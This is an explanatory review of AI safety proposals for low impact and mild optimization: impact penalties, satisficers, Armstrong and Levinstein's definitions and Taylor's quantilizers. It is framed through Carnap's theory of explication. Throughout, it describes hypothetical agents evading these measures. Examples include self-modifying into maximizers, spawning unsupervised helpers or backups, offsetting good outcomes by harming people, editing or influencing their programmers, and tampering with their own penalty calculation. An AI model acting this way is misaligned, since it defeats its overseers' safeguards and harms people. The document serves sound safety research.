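# Impact measures and quantilization as formal accounts of low impact and mild optimization

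## The two goals and the test for a clarified concept

Impact measures and quantilization are mathematical proposals from AI safety, the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. Both concern an agent, a system that chooses actions to score well on a stated objective. An impact measure is a formula for how much the agent changes the world, and designers usually subtract it from the agent's score as a penalty. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a trusted source, such as a human, might have taken, instead of always taking the top one.

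Low impact means that an agent should do its task while changing little else. Mild optimization means that it should do its task well enough and then stop searching for better solutions. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers published three proposals that turned these informal goals into mathematics: quantilizers for mild optimization, and relative reachability and attainable utility preservation for low impact. Philosophers have a fairly well-developed way of asking whether the mathematics captured the goals, split them into several, or replaced them with something else.

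### A vase and a pink car

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that if the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. An agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to all the others, so it can cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list everything that a robot could damage. The designer meant something closer to "move the box, and avoid side effects where you can", where a side effect is a change that the task did not call for.

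Low impact is an attempt to write that second clause once, for all tasks. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the present state of a room or a city may already reflect what people prefer, and a disruption moves things away from it. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hope about simplicity. A list of bad effects depends on everything people value, but "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that a system could learn with a manageable amount of training. If so, low impact would give some protection against mistakes in the objective that the designer didn't foresee.

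The usual example of mild optimization is a request to paint a car pink. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) posed the research problem of building a system that can paint all cars pink without turning everything within its reach into pink cars. In the version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, the system is meant to paint one car and stop. But a system that maximizes the probability of at least one pink car may keep going because it can't be certain it has succeeded. It will rank a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, and painting more cars may always raise the probability slightly.

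Mildness matters most when the objective is a proxy, a stated goal that differs from what the designers want. A proxy often tracks the real goal for ordinary actions but diverges from it for extreme ones. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Contributors to the Alignment Forum describe mild optimization as a way to mitigate this problem.

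Designers have reason to want both low impact and mild optimization. An agent with an impact penalty but no mildness would drive its impact toward zero as hard as it could, and such a search is likely to find any flaw in the penalty. A mild agent with no impact penalty might settle on an easy plan that happens to cover the galaxy in pink cars.

### The vocabulary of Markov decision processes

Most work on impact measures models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Time runs in steps, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build on the standard definition. It has a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment; a set of actions; a reward function r(s, a), the agent's score for taking action a in state s; a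 transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward k steps away by γᵏ. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

The room with the vase can be modeled with four states. In the first, the robot is at the door, where it starts, and the vase is whole. In the second, the robot has stepped to the side and the vase is whole. In the third and fourth, the robot has crossed the room, with the vase whole in the third and broken in the fourth. Going straight from the door takes one step and breaks the vase, while going around takes two steps and leaves it whole. The robot earns a reward of 1 on the step that completes the crossing and 0 on every other step, and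 the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The value of a state is the most discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onward, if it follows the best policy:

V(s) = max over policies of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

The Q-value of an action is the same quantity for an agent that takes that action first and follows the best policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the next state)

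At the door, the three actions come out as follows.

| First action | What happens | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Robot crosses at once, vase breaks | 1 |
| Around | Robot crosses in two steps, vase stays whole | 0.9 |
| No-op | Robot waits a step, then goes straight, vase breaks | 0.9 |

A maximizing robot goes straight, and would still do so with γ at 0.9999, where the detour lowers the score by one part in ten thousand. In the two lower rows, the detour that saves the vase scores exactly as much as idling for a moment and then breaking it, because the reward function doesn't depend on the vase.

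The example also shows how the two goals differ. A low-impact method changes the scores. If the designer subtracts a penalty λ once for a broken vase, going straight scores 1 − λ, and the robot goes around for any λ above 0.1. A mild method changes how the robot uses the scores to choose. A robot that accepts any score of at least 0.9 might go around, but it might as easily wait and then smash the vase, so mildness alone doesn't specifically protect the vase.

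A designer can also compute values for reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a second reward function gives 1 for every step at which the vase is whole. The starting state then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the state with the broken vase has a value of 0. The drop from 10 to 0 measures a loss that the task's own reward leaves out.

### Carnap's four criteria

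Penalizing the loss of the vase by λ was easy because everyone already knew that the vase mattered. A general penalty needs a definition of impact, and ordinary English does not supply one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication", and gave his fullest account of it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, one first uses examples and rough explanations to pin down which uses of the old concept are at issue. One then proposes an exact substitute, which should meet four criteria to a sufficient degree.

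Carnap illustrated his four criteria for a clarified concept with the step from "warmer", as things feel, to temperature. Pinder (2018) discusses this example in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. Similarity means that the new concept can replace the old one in most cases where people used it, and things that feel warmer mostly have higher temperatures. Exactness means explicit rules of use, which thermometers make possible. Fruitfulness means that the new concept helps people formulate general laws or theorems, as temperature does in the ideal gas law. Carnap ranked simplicity last and used it mainly to choose between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

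Carnap required a clarified concept to be similar to the old one, but he wrote that "considerable differences are permitted". His example was the zoologists' decision that whales are not fish. The everyday concept of fish had included whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower one because it supported more general statements about animals. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness are inherently in tension, because nobody could learn anything new from a substitute that matched the old concept perfectly. That seems right, and it means that a mismatch between a formula and the ordinary idea of impact is not by itself an objection to the formula. It also matters whether the difference makes the formula more fruitful.

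Carnap's standard of fruitfulness looks too narrow for engineering. Pinder proposes judging a new concept's fruitfulness by whether it serves the aim that led people to introduce it. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 to get a principled classification of bodies in the solar system, and the definition served that aim without appearing in any scientific law. For an impact measure, the aims include proving theorems about how agents will behave and also building agents that avoid side effects such as breaking vases.

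### Strawson's objection

Peter Strawson thought the whole method missed the point of philosophical problems. He argued in 1963 that someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, and that to offer a scientific replacement is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder gives the example of two people who wonder whether a plate is really warm or cold, because it feels warm to one and cold to the other. A thermometer would give them the plate's temperature but wouldn't resolve their puzzle about warmth.

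Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this reply inadequate because Strawson's puzzled person, unlike the bacteriologist, has a problem with the original tool, which here is the ordinary concept. He argues more modestly that trying to restate a claim exactly often shows that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. He adds that if the exact concept has agreed with the ordinary one in other cases, a result about the exact concept is some evidence about the ordinary one, and that one can translate a proof back into ordinary terms and see whether it still convinces. Pinder accepts that this works, but only if the old concept stays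 in use alongside the new one, since otherwise there is nothing to compare the results with.

The designer of a safe agent has something in common with both the bacteriologist and the puzzled person. Like the bacteriologist, the designer needs a tool, and would happily drop the word "impact" if something else kept the vase intact. But the designer needs the informal idea of impact to know what the tool is for. If a definition counted smashing the vase as zero impact, proving that an agent has zero impact under that definition would clearly be changing the subject. Pinder's condition therefore applies here with some force, so researchers have to keep checking the formula against the ordinary idea after they have written it down.

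Strawson's follow-up question, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* roughly puts it, is why we need the new concept if we can grasp the old one well enough to check the new one against it. In AI safety, a practical answer is that an agent of the kind described above maximizes a number, which somebody has to specify. Contributors to LessWrong, another discussion site for this research, therefore ask how to define low impact rigorously "in a way that a computer can understand".

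### What the evidence has to settle

The most basic test of a formal definition is whether it classifies clear cases as people do. Dutilh Novaes and Reck distinguish two ways to fail this test. A definition overgenerates if it covers things the old concept does not, and undergenerates if it leaves out things the old concept covers. In a pair of cases from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, but nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A penalty is too lax if it allows the robot to break the vase, and too strict if it stops the robot from ever cooking.

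A definition can also be useful by revealing a distinction that nobody had drawn, as Carnap's work on confirmation did. Carnap separated two things scientists might mean when they say that evidence confirms a hypothesis: that the hypothesis's probability given the evidence is above some threshold, or that the evidence makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. If the threshold is one half, evidence that raises a hypothesis from 1% to 20% confirms it only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that several plausible assumptions about confirmation jointly imply that every statement confirms every other. The absurdity disappears once one sees that some of the assumptions are about high probability and others about rising probability. Carnap himself had conflated the two senses in parts of his first edition. If work on impact measures has produced distinctions this useful,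 that would be good evidence of conceptual progress, even if every formula so far has failed.

It is hardest to judge whether a failure lies in the formula or in the informal idea of low impact. Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing the distance between the present state and the initial one, which would lead an agent to resist all change, including changes that other people make. Nobody means that by low impact, and a better formula might avoid it. Other failures may lie in the informal idea. In Arbital's example, designers accept that people will notice their cars are now pink, but not that the paint consists of tiny self-copying machines. Both are consequences of the finished task. If only human values can distinguish them, low impact does not have the hoped-for simple core, and no formula that leaves out values will capture it. Amodei and colleagues raise a related doubt when they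 call avoiding side effects a stand-in for not harming others' interests, since a side effect that everyone likes need not be avoided.

Clarifying a concept also differs from producing a safety method that works, and either can be achieved without the other. Arbital's entry on low impact describes two kinds of success. One is a definition that survives a few years of sceptical scrutiny. The other, which the entry calls "more nerve-racking", is a system that people have trained to make low-impact plans although nobody can define what it learned. Other fields also have methods that work without clarifying a concept. Dutilh Novaes and Reck discuss the economist Orley Ashenfelter's formula for Bordeaux wines, which uses summer temperature, rain at harvest and rainfall the previous winter to forecast prices decades ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The formula is useful to buyers, but they learn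 very little from it about what makes a wine good.

Conversely, a definition might be exact and agree with every clear case, yet require a calculation over every possible state of the world, which is easy for a room with four states but infeasible for a real kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in small grid-shaped environments as a proof of concept. They said that avoiding the bad behaviours they had identified was a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent, and they did not claim a complete solution, since there might be other bad incentives they had not considered.

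## Early accounts of low impact and mild optimization, 2011 to 2017

Researchers had described most of the ways a low-impact formula can fail before anyone published relative reachability or attainable utility preservation. They also knew that simple methods of mild optimization, such as capping the agent's score, don't work. Much of this early thinking appeared in forum posts and encyclopedia entries, so it is easy to mistakenly credit later papers with these discoveries.

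The two oldest texts are posts by Stuart Armstrong. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) discusses mild optimization. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), he asked for help in defining low impact. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) covers low impact at greater length. Its title page is dated 2015, but it reached most readers in May 2017, when Armstrong announced it in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (Armstrong, 2017).

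The two Arbital entries are harder to date because the surviving copies give no dates. Arbital's *Mild optimization* discusses Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, so at least that passage must be later than 28 September 2015, when she posted the idea according to GreaterWrong's index of forum posts, also titled *Mild Optimization*. The entry on low impact, which Yudkowsky created, mentions no existing work except Armstrong's "preliminary suggestions", so it probably predates the formulas of 2018. Yudkowsky's companion page, *Limited AGI*, was last changed in February 2017. Our best guess is therefore that both entries were written between 2015 and early 2017, though someone may have edited them later.

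### Capped scores and thresholds

Capping an agent's utility, for instance by making it 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, may not stop the agent from overdoing a task. The car-painting system described earlier has such a cap but keeps going because it can't be certain of success. Suppose each check of the paintwork halves the chance of failure. After n checks the expected utility is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which rises with every check and never reaches 1, so the agent never stops checking. More generally, according to Arbital, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if for every plan there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy.

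A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post suggested subtracting a penalty for the resources used from the number of paperclips made. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, the agent in the example above would stop after six checks, since a seventh raises the chance of success by only 1/128. This prevents endless checking, but it protects only the resources that the designer thought to penalize the agent for using.

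Another approach keeps the utility function and changes the decision rule. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. In Armstrong's example, an agent gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a threshold of 9, so it is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten. It has no need to make more or to keep recounting, but the rule does not forbid either. With a threshold of 0.95, plans with a 0.96 and a 0.99999999 chance of producing a pink car are equally acceptable, and the rule does not determine which the agent picks.

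Adding conditions to the rule may create new problems. Readers of the 2011 post discussed an agent that must also keep its expected utility above the threshold in the future. Armstrong replied that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expected utility could not fall without new evidence.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code has an easy way to meet its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. The argument rests on an inequality between expected utilities:

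E[U | there is an agent that maximizes U] ≥ E[U | there is an agent that satisfices U]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by becoming a maximizer and working out the strategy afterward. Armstrong sets aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximizer. Becoming a maximizer may be the easier route for an agent that is good at rewriting itself. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed rules against such moves, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

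Some readers objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would itself satisfy the threshold, whereas staying the same might not. Another reader asked why the agent would rewrite itself when it could just act as a maximizer would. A commenter called BruceyB replied with an example from a game show. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, and her expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her threshold.

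The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. An agent that picks a whole strategy before the toss could commit to refusing the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong concluded that such an agent already behaves as a maximizer. That seems too strong as a general claim. In this game only the best strategy reaches the threshold, but with a threshold of 8.5 both strategies would, and the agent would use whatever rule it has for choosing between acceptable strategies, as one commenter noted.

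The inequality shows that a satisficer loses no expected utility by becoming a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to become one, despite the post's title. The remaining worry is that a satisficer has no reason to avoid maximizing, which may be the easiest acceptable plan. One reader thought the actual problem was a satisficer that builds a maximizing helper to gather resources, since the helper might continue unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied.

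Arbital describes this weakness by distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of making decisions, and so would be willing to build a successor that decides the same way. It is reflectively stable if it also does not equally approve of switching to some other way. A satisficer is consistent because another satisficer may well meet its threshold, but it is not stable because a maximizer may meet the threshold too.

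Preventing an agent from editing its own code would not fully ensure that its optimization stays mild. Even a thermostat forces part of the world to a particular temperature, and at many steps in its reasoning, an agent can take the top-ranked option as easily as a random good one. Arbital therefore proposes to count any optimization by the agent's creations against the agent. Building a ruthless maximizer should not qualify as mild, however little effort it takes, but building another agent with the same limit on its optimization might. The entry describes Taylor's quantilizer as some progress, because it is not indifferent between becoming a maximizer and staying as it is.

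### Difficulties with low impact

The most literal reading of low impact is that an agent should affect as few things as possible. Arbital points out that every act affects everything. Even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert a minute force on atoms across the galaxy. If there are N particles within reach, every plan has an impact of N, so subtracting a penalty of λN from the utility of every plan leaves their order unchanged, and the agent acts as if it had no penalty. Yudkowsky also worried that the penalty might appear to work in training, while the agent had a crude model of the world in which its actions leave most things alone, and then stop working once the agent had learned enough physics. By then, the agent might be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

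It would be better to measure how far things move. Let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing, and suppose there is a sensible distance between any two outcomes o. The penalty for a policy π is then proportional to

E[ ‖(o | π) − (o | π₀)‖ ]

Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument that such a distance exists and keeps working when the agent's model of physics changes from atoms to quarks to quantum fields. He then considers what an agent would do if told to cure cancer with the smallest possible penalty.

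In a chaotic system, all of an agent's actions can have equally large measured impacts. Whatever the agent does, the weather a year later will differ from what it would have been, and most air molecules will be in different places. Since the agent incurs a penalty for these changes anyway, it may as well direct them toward its goal, and deliberately causing a hurricane might add no more to the penalty than a disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat. One possible repair is to count only foreseeable effects, but the agent might then release poison without penalty as long as it couldn't tell whom the poison would hurt.

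The penalty also encourages offsetting, where the agent undoes the good result of a task to avoid the penalty. For example, an agent that cured cancer would lower the death rate, and it could then kill enough people to bring the rate back to its old level.

The same reasoning gives the agent an incentive to freeze the world. It might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle, or spread across galaxies to keep everything else on its expected course. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing distance from the initial state, which has a simpler version of this problem. Comparing with inaction instead removes the incentive to resist changes that would have happened anyway (interference), but the agent still has an incentive to cancel the effects of its own actions (offsetting). A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post had already predicted that an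 AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects. Both ideas were therefore already known when Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworld versions of them in 2018.

Arbital credits Armstrong with a further difficulty, which involves two AIs with the same task. They normally share the work, but if either does nothing, the other will do all of it. Each can therefore calculate that it has almost no impact, even though together they change a great deal. A single agent could create the same situation by building itself a backup, a problem similar to the subagent problem that researchers later studied formally. The designer could make the agent count the backup's effect on later tasks, but an agent that minimizes its impact across tasks might also try to influence its programmers to give it less impactful tasks.

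The hardest of these problems may be distinguishing allowed consequences, such as people noticing their pink cars, from unwanted ones, such as self-copying paint. Yudkowsky considers a distinction based on what is typical, which does not mention human values. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice it, while few lead to runaway machines, so an agent might aim for the typical consequences of finishing its task. But if the task is to shut down a nuclear plant, we would want the agent to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, not to produce a typical amount. If no general rule works, designers could list the few permitted consequences of each task, or use the impact measure to find large effects for human review. Either would be useful, but the list would reintroduce some of the dependence on human values that low impact was meant to avoid.

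Yudkowsky also warned against penalties that can grow without limit. If the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to an event with a penalty of 10³⁰, that event adds 10¹⁰ to the expected penalty and may outweigh the task in the agent's decisions. To avoid this, penalties must not grow faster than the probabilities of the events shrink.

In the discussion of the Arbital entry, one commenter questioned whether anyone should define impact by hand, and preferred an agent that learns to predict which changes people would call problematic. The commenter argued that such an agent could learn that big changes are often important, and would do at least as well as one with a separate measure of impact. The entry's author replied that people can only check so much. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day cover 440 items daily, so they would miss a catastrophe that the agent ranks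 1,000th on its list of concerns. The author also feared that a learned notion of impact would fail in some odd case once the agent had new options, as image classifiers fail on certain patterns of static. We find the commenter's approach more practical, since nobody had a definition that worked, but the reply makes the stronger case that a definition would be worth having.

### How the two goals complement each other

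These difficulties help to explain why Arbital calls mild optimization and low impact complementary. An agent that drives its impact as low as possible might build a galaxy-wide weather-control system, but nobody would arrive at that plan by looking for one with fairly low impact. Arbital adds that designers should still try to make the impact measure and the mildness each safe on its own, with the other as a backup.

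Mild optimization would probably help prevent an AI from freezing the universe, because finding a way to do that takes an extreme search. It would probably help less when two AIs each expect the other to do the work, because each can conclude that its own impact is small without such a search. That problem has to be fixed in the impact measure itself.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's definitions

The most detailed formal proposal of the period is Armstrong and Levinstein's. Their agent maximizes

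U = u − λR

where u is the utility from the task, R is the impact penalty and λ is its weight (they write μ). They want u to have an upper limit that the agent can approach without much difficulty, so that no gain on the task can justify an enormous penalty.

R compares the actual world with one in which the AI was never switched on. In the thought experiment that defines this alternative, the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. An AI has low impact if the world given X is "not too dissimilar" from the world given ¬X. The designers can make the chance of ¬X as small as they like, since they only need probabilities conditional on it.

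This baseline differs from a policy of doing nothing because it also penalizes the AI for people's reactions to the fact that it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore seal the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is on. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the designers would likely try again if the signal failed.

Comparing complete descriptions of the world does not work, since one world contains a running AI and the other doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein's main answer is coarse graining, which means grouping worlds that agree on a long list of measurements. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

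R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

The hope is that, with millions or billions of varied measurements, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that had taken control could set them all to their expected values, so the penalty has to stop it before it takes control. Chaos is less of a problem here than in Yudkowsky's examples, because the formula compares predictions. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election. The AI could not have foreseen this, so the predicted probabilities of the two election results barely differ between X and ¬X.

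Taking the maximum, however, can make a large change look small. Suppose that the future is equally likely to fall into any of a billion groups of worlds without the AI, and into any of a billion other groups with it. R is then one billionth, although the two sets of groups don't overlap. Armstrong's 2012 post added up the differences over all groups, which would detect this change.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest taking a large set of utility functions, ideally covering everything people may care about, and asking how much difference it makes to each of them whether the AI is on:

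R = max over u′ and S of | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X) |

Here u′ is one of the utility functions and S is a set of other facts about the world. The formula measures how well things are expected to go. Attainable utility preservation later used a set of auxiliary reward functions too, but it measures how much the agent could achieve under each.

A different idea equates low impact with being undetectable. If no trace remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who receives randomly chosen data about the world, say fifty years on. They define R as the fraction of the data the reasoner needs before the data is more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis, that the AI was on or that it was off, as under the other. A larger R means a smaller impact, so a designer would have to reverse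 it, for instance by using 1 − R, before subtracting it as a penalty.

Their last suggestion is to compare only the shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their variances and peaks, since a powerful optimizer would probably make the future much less varied. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of divergence between distributions, can't be used because it is infinite when X has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other. They mention bounded alternatives but leave open whether these would work. An AI might also thoroughly optimize the world and still produce a distribution with the right shape.

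### Letting the desired effect through

An AI with no impact is useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein need some way to allow the effect that the designers want. The designers could start with a very large λ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the AI from inaction to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting, because even the news that the AI did something could affect economic policy or the future of AI.

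Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to exempt a specific output from the penalty. If the AI sends a message O, the penalty compares the world given X and O with the world given ¬X and O, and a backup system sends random messages so that O could also occur without the AI. The penalty then excludes the effects of the message itself but still covers anything else the AI does. They state that this does nothing to make the message safe.

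To limit that danger, they suggest conditioning on a result that could have happened without the AI. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. The designers announce afterwards whether the chosen stock beat all the others. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, so success without the AI is unlikely but not bizarre. The AI has to keep the world close to one in which a random pick won, and its advice makes a winning pick more likely.

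Their most elaborate scheme has two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice computes the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, and each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so each AI can give its correct answer and still count as having low impact. In fact both are on, and the laser hits. The scheme would fail if the AIs were robots that could see each other, because each would then have to explain away evidence that the other was active. In a comment on Armstrong's announcement, Vanessa Kosoy raised a more basic objection. If the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe system that only solves the equations. If they need the AI to work out the physics, even a "correct" coordinate might be dangerous, because it could affect the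 world in a way nobody intended.

Armstrong and Levinstein list several unsolved problems. The AI might find a loophole they missed. It calculates the penalty R with its own probability estimates, so modifying the part that makes those estimates could change what R means. More generally, they expect an agent to try to change any goal that is not an ordinary utility function, and R is not one. A series of low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together. Designers could make each AI indifferent to the others, but Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch and say that patching ends only "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

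### Side effects as a machine learning problem

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain and OpenAI, included side effects among five practical research problems for machine learning. They too considered comparing the agent's behaviour with a passive policy, such as a robot standing still, but suddenly stopping is not always passive, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggested starting instead from a policy known to be safe, though not very effective, and improving it. They noted that a measure of change depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan could count as unchanging or as constantly changing.

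Two other suggestions from Amodei and colleagues did not need a measure of distance between worlds. One was to learn the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. The other was to penalize influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. A known measure of influence is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions could carry about its future state. Amodei and colleagues showed that empowerment measures precision of control more than size of effect. A button that cuts power to a million houses gives the agent only two options, press or don't press, so it provides at most one bit of empowerment. If somebody nearby is writing down everything the agent does, empowerment is at its maximum even though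 the impact may be small. A penalty on empowerment could also lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking the vase later. They still thought that variants were worth exploring, because empowerment captures a very general notion of influence in a simple formula.

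## Quantilizers, 2015 to 2016

A satisficer can accept any plan that scores well enough, however strange the plan is. In September 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits this strangeness directly. It can depart from trusted behaviour only by a fixed factor, so Taylor could prove a limit on the harm that a mistaken objective can do. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that accidentally crashes the stock market while trying to make money on it. Taylor's paper appears in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*, the proceedings of a 2016 workshop at a large AI conference.

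Quantilization grew out of an earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, about systems that should avoid edge cases. Training examples mark out a domain in which people can judge confidently, and designers can try to keep a system inside that domain by comparing its behaviour with a "natural" distribution. A quantilizer makes the same kind of comparison when it chooses actions.

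### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer picks a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as a person doing the task. The agent ranks these actions by their expected proxy utility U. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their combined probability under D reaches q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

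Suppose D describes how people respond to a request for a pink car, and U is the chance that at least one car ends up pink. With invented numbers, the agents would choose as follows.

| Action | Probability under D | U | 0.2-quantilizer | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car with a brush | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use a spray can | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the car to a body shop | 0.0999 | 0.99 | 0.4995 | 0.999 | 0 |
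| Paint every car in the street | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 1 |

The 0.1-quantilizer keeps the last two actions, whose probabilities add up to 0.1, and makes each ten times as likely as before. It paints the whole street once in 1,000 times. The 0.2-quantilizer also needs half of the spray can's probability to reach 0.2, so it makes that action only 2.5 times as likely and the two better ones five times as likely. Expected utility is 0.839 under D, 0.945 for the 0.2-quantilizer, 0.990 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 0.9999 for the maximizer, which paints the street every time.

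At q = 1 the agent imitates D. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer, but *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) notes that it can still choose only actions in the support of D, meaning those with some probability under D. In the example, the agent is fully a maximizer by q = 0.0001 and always paints the street. It still won't cover the galaxy in pink cars, because that action has no probability under D.

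The fraction q is a share of the probability under D, not of the number of actions. An agent could think of a thousand trivial variants of painting the street, which would crowd the top of a list that counted every action equally. But the variants together still have a probability of only 0.0001 under D, so the 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them no more often than before.

For moderate values of q, a designer can approximate a quantilizer by sampling. Drawing 1,000 actions from D and choosing at random among the best ten gives roughly a 0.01-quantilizer. Best-of-N sampling, later used with language models, is closely related. But if q is one in a billion, this takes far too many samples. The agent would have to search for good actions while still respecting their probabilities under D, and there is no obvious efficient way to do that in general. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts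 on the subject, accordingly describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action a, meaning harm that the proxy utility leaves out. Taylor suggested measuring it by how much worse the action is than doing nothing, according to the designers' true utility function V:

c(a) = max{ 0, E[V | do nothing] − E[V | a] }

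Impact measures often compare an action with inaction too, but they have to compute the comparison, whereas a quantilizer does not. Neither the agent nor its designers need to know c, as long as c is never negative.

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. It multiplies the probability of the actions it keeps by 1/q, gives the action at the cutoff whatever probability remains, and drops the rest. So for every action,

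Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = (1/q) E_D[c]

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of D for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times that of D for a 0.01-quantilizer.

The bound also limits the probability of a catastrophe. If c is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. If D takes a catastrophic action once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. It reaches that rate only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%, and it never takes one if they all rank lower. When a capable agent has a flawed objective, it seems wise to expect a rate near the upper limit. MIRI gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness.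 A badly specified objective might score this plan very highly, and a maximizer could then adopt it every time.

The guarantee limits harm only relative to D, so it offers little protection if this trusted source is dangerous. If D causes a catastrophe in 1% of decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer might cause one in every decision without violating the bound.

### Why no other rule does better

Many other rules would keep an agent near D, but Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy utility of any rule that keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times D's for every non-negative cost function.

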